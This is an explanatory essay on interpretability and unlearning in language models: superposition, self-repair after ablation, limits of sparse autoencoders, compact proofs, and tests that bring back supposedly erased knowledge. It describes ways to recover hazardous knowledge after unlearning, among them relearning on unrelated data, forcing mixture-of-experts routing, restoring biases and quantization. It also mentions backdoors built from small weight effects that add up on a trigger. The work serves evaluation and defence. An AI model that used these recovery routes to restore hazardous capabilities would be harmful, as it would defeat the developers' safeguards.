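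Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that even tiny networks can store more features than they have neurons. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of values across several neurons, and the directions overlap. We therefore can't count on removing a feature by deleting one neuron, as we could if each neuron represented one feature.

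Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C. Each feature's pattern can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the neurons' values point along that feature's arrow, then applies ReLU. When only B is on, the reading for B is 1, and the measurements for A and C are −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. This identifies which feature is on, provided features rarely occur together.

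Now we remove A by subtracting whatever part of the values points along A's arrow. In this example, A's arrow lies along the first neuron, so this is the same as deleting that neuron:

| Features on | Neuron values | Reading for B | Values after removing A | Reading for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | (0, 0.87) | 0.75 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | (0, −0.87) | 0 |
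| B and C | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The edit removes A, but it also reduces the readings of B and C to 0.75 of their former strength. Multiplying the readings by 4/3 would fix this when only one of B and C is on. It can't help when both are on, because their values now cancel completely. Any linear edit of the two neurons that removes A has this problem, because the three arrows add up to zero, so turning A into zero makes B and C exact opposites.

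We could remove A cleanly by cutting it off before it reaches these neurons, but only if it arrived on its own connection. In a deep network, A would usually arrive from earlier neurons that it shares with other features.

Large models have thousands of neurons per layer, so their features can overlap much less. If two features overlap by only 0.1, removing one feature's direction leaves the other at 0.99 of its strength, and an engineer may not care about the difference. But a proof must also account for the combined effect of many small overlaps. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 1,000 others, those others could in principle change its reading by 100. A change that large almost never happens, because few features are on at once and many of their effects cancel, but verification would require proving this.

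### Components that take over from others

Researchers often ablate a network's components one at a time to find which ones produce a behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that this method can be badly misleading. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred answer.

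Each layer adds something to the logit, so a layer's own contribution can be compared with how far the logit falls when that layer is ablated. When attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Ablating a layer that had contributed 10 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 3.

The compensation came partly from a later attention layer, which contributed more to the answer, and partly from some of the late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but here lowered it less. Researchers had earlier found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had caused them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. *Explorations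 of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the effect in several families of models when single attention heads are ablated on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

A small change after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the component was unused, because other components may have taken over its function. McGrath and colleagues add that a network may best withstand the loss of its more important components. A researcher who lists the components that are active during virology answers may also miss a backup that does very little until the main component is gone. The company could then delete everything on the list and find that the model still answers virology questions.

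Backups make it unreliable to infer which components a network needs from a few ablations. They don't undermine a proof about the edited network, because that proof covers whatever the remaining components do. The Chinchilla experiments covered only factual recall and whole layers, so they don't show how often an individual feature has a backup.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete search of a tiny network may not reveal how it works. One way to compute XOR, the "exclusive or" of two inputs, is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Only the first method computes whether both inputs are on. To show that a network never computes this internally, we would need to know which method it uses.

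Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit in it. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 such labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

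They also searched in the other direction, starting with two methods of computing XOR and looking for each in the network. To test a match causally, they checked whether changing the neurons' values had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the method. Both methods passed this test perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that it may be easier to narrow down the explanations of a network with little spare capacity.

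These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree about what the network computes, because the same method in two places is counted as two explanations. The networks are also far smaller than any language model. But *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar conflict in published work, where two research teams explained the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

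Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. That standard is reasonable for adjusting a model, but it isn't enough to show that a behaviour is gone. Showing that would require something like the blocking sets in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which every circuit for the behaviour relies on.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

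Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for separating features that share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activity of one layer of the model into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero on any one input, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature, based on the texts that activate it. If $h$ is the layer's activity and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version, then

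$$h = \hat h + r,$$

where $r$ is a remainder that the features don't capture.

The remainder $r$ makes it hard to remove a capability. Suppose the company deletes every feature labelled as virology. If it then passes only the rebuilt activity to the next layer, the model loses $r$, which harms its other abilities. But adding $r$ back also lets through any virology it contains.

The size of the remainder depends on the tool and the layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives figures for a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to rebuild the activity of many layers. The model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. Switching off a layer's neurons lowered the model's performance. Rebuilding the neurons' activity from features instead recovered over 90 per cent of the lost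 performance in the first layer, but only 13 per cent in the last. This crosscoder had just 1,536 features for 17 places in the model, and a larger one would probably leave less out.

Averages like these also give little information about unusual inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders on five small open models, along with transcoders, which imitate a layer of ordinary neurons instead of rebuilding their own input. They replaced one word of a sentence with a dictionary synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only eight or nine of the sparse autoencoder's 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about two remained. In one example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen changed from the biological sense of "culture"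 to the workplace sense, so an auditor relying on those features would have approved the request.

Some of this instability comes from the model. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym changes, and an accurate description of its activity should change in those cases too. To separate the model's contribution from the stand-in's, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the gap between the two. They drew a region around the activity produced by rewordings of a sentence, then proved a limit on the stand-in's error in any one number, anywhere in that region.

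For the sparse autoencoder in an early layer of GPT-2, this limit was below 1 on average, but the model's own activity varied by about as much between rewordings. The limit grew in later layers. Attacks found larger real errors there too, so the growth doesn't come only from the verifier overestimating the error. Retraining one of the autoencoders with the limit as part of its objective cut the limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 under every rewording in the region.

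Ladner and Althoff note that a stand-in can match the model closely in the region but have no feature for something unsafe that the model represents elsewhere. Even if the stand-in scored perfectly on this test, an auditor who read every label and found no mention of virology could not conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides certificates for attention, proving, for example, that the same tokens continue to receive the most attention across a bounded set of small changes to an input. Other methods handle larger models but give no guarantees. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces connections between features in models with up to 9 billion parameters by fitting a sparse linear formula to recorded activity. The method deliberately drops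 weak connections and puts whatever the formula misses into an error term. This is sensible when the goal is a readable map, but a claim that no pathway exists has to account for the omitted connections too.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove that it reaches a certain accuracy. The proof assumes that any unexplained parts take the values that most reduce accuracy, so gaps in the explanation can lower the accuracy they can prove. They describe this as a form of ablation that uses worst-case values instead of zeros.

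"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" uses a small transformer as its test case. The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward layers. The experiment used 151 copies, each trained from a different random starting point, which gave the right answer on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average.

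They worked out how the model does this by studying its weights. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For the sequence 10, 5, 12, 9, the number 12 gets about 90 per cent of the attention, 10 gets about 8 per cent, and the model outputs 12. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left the average accuracy essentially unchanged.

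The simplest proof ignores this explanation and runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The method soon becomes impossible as sequences get longer.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. In the example, the last number is 9 and the largest is 12. The proof checks simpler sequences that contain 12, 9 and at most one other number, such as (10, 10, 12, 9) and (5, 5, 12, 9). The model's output on the original sequence is a kind of mixture of its outputs on the simpler sequences made from the same numbers, so if it is right on all of those, it must also be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and the proof saves further work by reusing intermediate results. It takes about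 $2^{25}$ (34 million) operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues used more of the explanation. Since attention depends mostly on a number's size, the proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst member of the group every time. They combined several such shortcuts into 100 further proof strategies. Here are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

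| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers, with careful bounds | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, with crude bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the path that bypasses attention, with crude bounds | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the differences come entirely from the proofs. The proofs in the third and fourth rows differ only in how they add up worst cases. Crude bounds take the worst case of each term separately, as interval arithmetic does, and so ignore what the terms have in common. Using careful bounds, which account for the shared part, doubled the guaranteed accuracy here.

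The guarantee also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Gross and colleagues simplify the attention scores to a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. For models that came closer to this pattern, proofs of about the same length gave higher guarantees. Compact proofs can therefore be used to measure how good an explanation is, and there was no good way to do this in the XOR experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science and judge compact proofs promising for similar reasons, though Jaburi also wrote the text of one of the proofs in *Compact Proofs*.

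A guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong, so it doesn't prove that the model never fails. The models actually fail on about 13,000 sequences on average. The proof establishes which sequences it covers, so it supports the claim that the model never errs on those. For a safety claim, however, the dangerous inputs may well be among those the proof couldn't cover.

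### How small errors make a proof empty

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to larger proofs. Gross and colleagues call the parts of a model that they can't explain "noise", and find that worst-case noise grows quickly over successive calculations. The attention scores, for example, come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, and so is their product. But when the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the parts left out combine in the worst way, the error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error. The guarantee is then vacuous, meaning that it establishes only what we already knew, such as that accuracy is at least zero.

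The same thing happens from layer to layer. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and the layer can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to $K$. If $e_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, then

$$e_l = K e_{l-1} + \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 1$, the limit after 12 layers is 0.12. With $K = 2$ it is about 41, and after 24 layers it is over 167,000. The real errors may partly cancel and stay near 0.01, but a proof can't rely on that without a reason. *BlockCert* (2025), which extracts simplified versions of the blocks in models with up to 3 billion parameters, uses an inequality of this form to combine their errors. The proof assistant Lean checks the reasoning, but this doesn't reduce $K$.

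*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* applies compact proofs to a real but very small language model. Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one task, whereas a crosscoder could in principle supply the explanation for any model. The proposed proof moves through the model one layer at a time, using the same inequality to carry the error forward. Within a layer, it assumes that a single feature dominates each neuron and counts the effects of all other features as error.

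In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only about 30 per cent of the total input to a neuron, so this error is large. Adding a penalty during training raised the share to 80 per cent but also increased the error in rebuilding the model's activity by about a fifth. In one layer, a milder penalty let the dominant features alone keep 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, up from 10 per cent without it. The method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of ordinary neurons, but its bound for the whole 33-million-parameter model is still vacuous.

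### Looking for parts in the weights

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights instead of its activity. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any one input. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For some input vectors, only one of the two parts contributes to the output, even though no weight in the original matrix is zero and both inputs affect both outputs. The second part gives (0, 0) on the vector (1, 1), and the first part gives (0, 0) on (1, −1). If the training data contained only multiples of these two vectors, we could say that the matrix contains two independent mechanisms.

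The parts add up exactly to the original weights, so the decomposition leaves no remainder, unlike a sparse autoencoder. The claim that a part doesn't matter still needs checking, because a part can be idle on one input and active on another. The second part is idle on (1, 1), but on (1, 0) it changes the output from (2, 2) to (3, 1). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train the decomposition by randomly ablating parts that seem unnecessary for an input and requiring the output to stay the same. Random ablation is a much weaker check than the worst-case ablation in a compact proof, for the same reason that random testing is weaker than a solver. Their demonstrations used toy models, where they could check the parts against a known answer.

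Another approach is to train networks whose parts are easier to separate, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They pruned the model to find the circuit for each of several simple, hand-made tasks. The circuits were often small enough to follow by eye, with neurons that matched recognisable concepts.

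Sparse weights make it useful again to search the network's graph for paths, as a compiler does, because a zero weight is a missing connection. If no chain of non-zero weights leads from an input to an output, that input cannot affect the output. A computer can check this almost instantly without reasoning about values.

How much this helps depends on the network's depth. In a layered network with 1,000 neurons per layer, where each neuron reads from three in the layer before, an output neuron depends on at most 3 neurons one layer back, 27 three layers back and 729 six layers back. Seven layers back, the limit is 2,187, more than the layer contains, so tracing the graph may again show that everything is reachable. To rule out a pathway in a deeper network, we would have to show that some connections never carry a signal, which requires the same reasoning about values as before.

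Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser reduced what a model of a given size could do, although larger models offered a better balance between sparsity and capability. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while the largest language models with published weights have a trillion or more.

### Whether an explanation can cover every input

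Ladner and Althoff propose checking a language model one block at a time. Each block's proof would assume that the block's inputs lie within a certain range, and another proof would show that the previous block's outputs stay within that range. If a proof failed, the developer could retrain that block, much as Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder. So far the proofs can't be connected, because the range they can handle for the autoencoder in the middle of GPT-2 is about five times too small. Even a complete series of proofs would cover only rewordings of particular sentences, not every prompt.

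But the missing explanation may not exist in a usable form. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why errors don't build up through the layers. The errors may simply cancel, as random numbers do. A proof would then have to work through the numbers in detail, and an explanation would save little work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also reports that compact proofs and provably correct circuits still work only on small models.

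Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what the unexplained parts typically do, assuming that those parts' errors are unrelated unless someone finds a connection. Such an estimate might work for much larger models, and it could be more informative than testing if it detected rare failures that the test samples missed. But it would no longer be sound, and the assumption is least safe when someone has reason to break it. Someone planting a backdoor arranges small effects across many weights so that they add up on one trigger, and an attacker searches for a prompt on which the model's errors reinforce one another.

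## Removing capabilities from trained language models and seeing what returns

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Nobody can yet prove a useful claim about how a full-size language model responds to every prompt, so researchers have to judge the edit by experiment. After a successful edit, the model fails questions on the topic. Researchers then try to bring the knowledge back to find out whether it is gone or only hidden.

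### Unlearning by further training

Most methods train the model a little more, with part of the usual goal reversed. The developer collects a forget set, which contains texts on the topic to be removed, and a retain set, which contains texts the model should still handle well. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead. Since this can easily damage everything else the model does, a common variant called gradient difference minimises

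$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more protection to the retained abilities.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a few of the model's layers so that hazardous texts produce disturbed internal activity, while other texts produce nearly the same activity as before. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is about a hazardous topic such as virology. A cruder method trains the model on false answers until it is more likely to give them than the correct ones.

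### Pruning neurons and experts

Other methods delete components and need no further training. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to write code, which they chose because it is powerful but safe to study. They measured how active each neuron $n$ was on average, ignoring signs, on code and on general text, and gave it the score

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\text{average activity on the forget set}}{\text{average activity on the retain set} + \epsilon},$$

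where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. One that averages 3 on code and 2.5 on other text scores about 1.2, so it stays longer even though it is five times as active on code. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the top 2 per cent, measured again, and repeated this 50 times. Measuring again should catch backups that take over from deleted neurons, like those McGrath and colleagues found, and it worked slightly better than deleting everything at once.

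Pruning OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, cut its accuracy at predicting code by about 80 per cent and its accuracy on other text by about 20 per cent. With the loss on other text limited to 5 per cent, pruning could remove about 35 per cent of the accuracy on code. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from prose. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the largest gap between the loss on code and the loss on other text was 59.6 percentage points for pruning neurons in the feed-forward layers and 28.4 for pruning neurons in the attention layers. But in Pythia, a model of similar size, the largest gap was about the same for both kinds of layer.

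These numbers reflect a trade-off: a neuron that serves both code and prose gets a low score and isn't pruned, so whatever it contributes to code stays in the model. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) lists selective pruning among several training-free methods, including one that ranks neurons by their effect on private data.

In a mixture-of-experts model, deleting whole experts might remove a capability. But unlearning can lower the test score by changing the router so that virology questions go to experts that know little virology, while the experts that know it keep their weights. *GRIP* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods hide knowledge this way. Testers could recover the knowledge by forcing the model to use particular experts. This requires full access to the model, which anyone who downloads published weights has.

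*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trains hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can later delete. Deleting them and then applying a light round of RMU removed about as much of this knowledge as the strongest unlearning methods that edit weights in place. The use of RMU after deletion suggests that some of the knowledge remained outside the deleted experts.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

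A low score on the forget set is a poor definition of success. In *Position*, a paper subtitled *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue for the older definition, which compares the edited model with one retrained from scratch without the data. Let $D$ be the full training set, $F$ the forget set and $R$ everything else. Training involves random choices, so retraining on $R$ could produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if

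$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the edited model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained only on $R$, and $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over possible models. In practice researchers settle for a small distance between the two distributions, or between the outputs that the two kinds of model give.

Yoon, Jun and No argue that most of what researchers now call unlearning should have other names. They classify gradient ascent as suppression, because it makes certain outputs less likely, and RMU as obfuscation. They classify replacing one fact with another as editing, and teaching a model to answer "I don't know" as refusal. Any of these may be useful, but none in general produces the model that training without the data would have produced.

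Comparison with the retrained model also shows when a method has removed too much. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from TOFU, a benchmark built on biographies of 200 invented authors. The model's answers about the forgotten authors were scored from 0 to 1 by how far they overlapped with the correct ones. A model that had never seen those authors scored about 0.4, because a sensible guess shares many words with the right answer. One unlearning method drove the score down to 0.02, partly by answering in unreadable characters. A lower score is therefore not always better, since this output is nothing like that of a model that never saw the authors.

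TOFU can include a retrained reference model because the biographies enter the model through fine-tuning, and repeating a short fine-tuning run takes little compute. Pretraining, the original training of a large language model, usually takes much more to repeat. Yoon, Jun and No examine four benchmarks. Two of them, TOFU and MUSE, include a retrained model, though some later users of TOFU leave it out. RWKU, which covers real-world facts, doesn't include one, and neither does WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber-security.

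The company with the virology model would also have to decide which documents count as "virology", including whether general cell biology does. Even if it could retrain without every virology paper, the new model might still answer some virology questions by reasoning from the biology left in its training data. Meeting the retraining standard shows that certain data had no influence on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a capability.

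### How a relearning test works

A relearning test compares how quickly the edited model regains the capability with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. Without that comparison, it would be unclear whether the retraining had taught the capability from scratch. The test is evidence that knowledge remained in the weights only if the edited model learns faster. The comparison model should otherwise have the same capabilities as the edited one, since any model that is strong in cell biology will learn virology quickly.

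Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning on facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place. After unlearning all of the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't reveal when an unrelated organisation was founded, so a correct answer about the organisation must come from information that was already in the weights before retraining.

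Their definition of removal follows the same idea. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but a model could instead have been trained in a world where the year was 1949. If someone could tell from the unlearned weights which of the two worlds the model came from, the weights still contain the information. Formally, removal requires the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer to be zero.

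Deeb and Roger used Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. In each case the unlearning could cost at most 5 per cent of the accuracy on retained questions. The model retrained on 628 facts and then answered questions about 157 others. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

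For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. Guessing can't explain this, because a model that knows nothing gets only about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 70 per cent, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 36 per cent. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment, RMU changed the model so heavily that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, but retraining still restored most of the forgotten dates.

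Every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about the twentieth century, so there is no control model that never learned these facts, and the argument depends on the facts being independent of each other. To test the method on facts that were certain to be independent, Deeb and Roger also invented people with random birth years. A model never trained on these people reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy on some of the birth years after retraining on the others, not far above guessing.

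### Reading the residue in the weights

In a small enough network, researchers can look directly for traces of an erased capability. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise when a logical formula is true. A typical formula has 16 inputs and four clauses, each of which is true when four particular inputs are all on. A first-layer neuron that detects a clause has large positive weights on that clause's inputs, so researchers can read the clauses from the weights. Each clause serves as one piece of knowledge, and it counts as erased when the network no longer recognises it but still recognises the others.

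They compared three ways of erasing a clause. One was gradient ascent. Another, the task vector method, trains a copy of the network to be better at the clause, records how each weight changed, and subtracts those changes from the original. In the last, distillation, a student network learns to copy the original's answers on data that leaves the clause out. The table gives the median number of passes through the data (epochs) that each network then needed to detect the clause again 80 per cent of the time, with a limit of 60:

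| Erased by | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, in the 46% of runs that recovered |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, in the 83% of runs that recovered |
| Distillation | 17 | no recovery | no recovery |

The last column is the most informative because the training data contained no example of the erased clause. The clause could return because gradient ascent and the task vector method had suppressed it with only a very small change to the weights. The weights that encoded it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. The distilled student's weights were at a distance of about 1.

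The student is also the closest of these networks to one that never knew the clause. It needed 17 epochs of training on the clause itself, compared with 7 and 10 for the edited networks. A relearning test is meant to detect this difference in speed.

Kodama and colleagues then asked why unrelated training undoes an erasure. The weights might drift away from a shallow edit and restore the clause by chance, or training on the other clauses might reverse the edit. They measured how much of each movement of the weights lay along the line of the original edit. For a clause with four inputs, random drift would give an average of about 0.4, and the measured values were between 0.91 and 1. They interpreted this as evidence of a reversal. The evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because the weights for a clause's inputs all play the same role and may tend to rise and fall together whatever the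 cause. The weights of clauses that nobody had erased moved in much the same way.

### Which training brings the knowledge back

In language models, too, training on harmless data can restore what an edit removed, an effect called benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of this data matters much less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded. BLUR reported that more returns when the new texts are closer to the forgotten subject, but it trained for one pass through each set of texts, and the sets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When every model was trained for the same number of steps and scored at its best point, most of the effect of topic disappeared. After an edit to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter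 did.

That result may mean the model retained some knowledge of wizards, since the filler text couldn't have taught it any. But the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so it could also have risen because the damaged model started writing fluent sentences again.

In their main experiment, they made Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the TOFU biographies, forget ten authors. They used a stricter measure of recovery, counting it only if the model produced an author's exact full name. One retraining set asked about the same ten authors but never for their names, with questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, with the same wording as the test.

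After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored nothing, even though it repeatedly included the missing names. The second set never mentioned the forgotten authors but brought their names back within a few steps. Yoon, Hong and colleagues conclude that sentence form matters more than subject. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45, compared with 0.23), by a measure based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The pattern held for two other unlearning methods, and for one of them the second set restored the names completely.

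A tester who had tried only the obvious data, more text about the forgotten authors, would have reported that the names were gone. Yoon, Hong and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, and report that this suppresses the effect. The rewording makes the knowledge harder to recover by this route, but may or may not reduce how much of it is left.

### Recovering a feature by changing one number

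A test that can't teach the model anything doesn't need a never-trained model for comparison. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran such a test on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. It compressed 16 input features into four numbers, so the features had to share space, as in superposition. In the clearest case, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues trained the network to stop outputting B, then restored a single number, B's output bias, to its value before this training.

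Suppose B's output is ReLU of a score, and the score is B's strength minus A's strength plus the bias. Suppression has moved the bias from −0.1 to −1.2. For inputs of strength 0.8, this gives:

| Input | Score after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with the old bias | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A only | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
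| neither | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

The suppressed network outputs zero for everything, but the underlying score still ranks B highest, and the old bias raises that score above zero. The last column shows a false recovery, in which taking the absolute value makes the B output active again, but most strongly when B is absent. A test using only inputs containing B would count this as a success.

Samanta and colleagues measured detection as the chance that an input with B scores higher than an input without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Across 100 networks of this kind, restoring the bias raised this figure from 0.505 to 0.815. A matched group of 30 networks scored 0.853 before suppression. Recovery was partial, and at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of inputs containing B. The absolute-value change scored 0.159, far worse than guessing.

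The same change did much less in other set-ups. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias brought the score back to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In the main experiment, the part of the network that compresses the input had been frozen, so B's signal was bound to survive there. When Samanta and colleagues let that part train at full speed too, B's signal shrank from 0.2 to about 0.002 and restoring the bias recovered nothing (0.501). Training on the other 15 outputs was enough to cause most of this shrinkage, because B interfered with them and reducing its signal improved the network.

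Even then some of B remained. A simple linear classifier trained to find B in the four compressed numbers did little better than guessing, but a more flexible one, made of decision trees, scored 0.72. Adding a little noise made the flexible classifier fail too. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave the same way, and their recovery requires a bias saved from before the suppression.

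Yoon, Jun and No point to a related effect in language models, where quantization (rounding the weights to save memory) can reveal supposedly forgotten information. Rounding adds no facts about the topic, so whatever appears afterwards must already have been in the model.

### A strong method under the same test

Unlearning has improved since 2024, and one recent method does far less damage to a model's other abilities. McKinney and colleagues call it K-FADE. Gradient ascent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the forget set, whatever that does to everything else. K-FADE also estimates how sensitive the retained outputs are to each combination of weight changes, stores the result in a matrix $G$, and takes the step

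$$\theta \;\rightarrow\; \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the direction that most quickly raises the loss on the forget set, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is a Gauss-Newton step, a standard tool from optimisation.

A model might have two weights that affect the forget set equally, while its retained outputs are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second. Gradient ascent would move both weights equally, whereas K-FADE would move the first only a hundredth as far as the second. For the same effect on the forget set, K-FADE would disturb the retained outputs about 1/25 as much. The matrix for a real model would be far too large to store, so most of the technical work is approximating it.

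McKinney and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.4 to 57.2 per cent. RMU gave similar results on both tests, but it changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions nearly twice as much, according to a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

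K-FADE also came close to the retraining standard on TOFU. The benchmark measures how strongly a model prefers right answers to plausible wrong ones, and tests statistically whether it differs from the retrained model. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference. With a tenth of the authors forgotten, K-FADE scored 0.85 and the best competing method scored 0.02. This is good evidence that the models match on one statistic, but a reader could still easily tell them apart. When asked which genre a forgotten author writes in, the retrained model confidently invented an answer, while the K-FADE model repeated fragments of the author's name.

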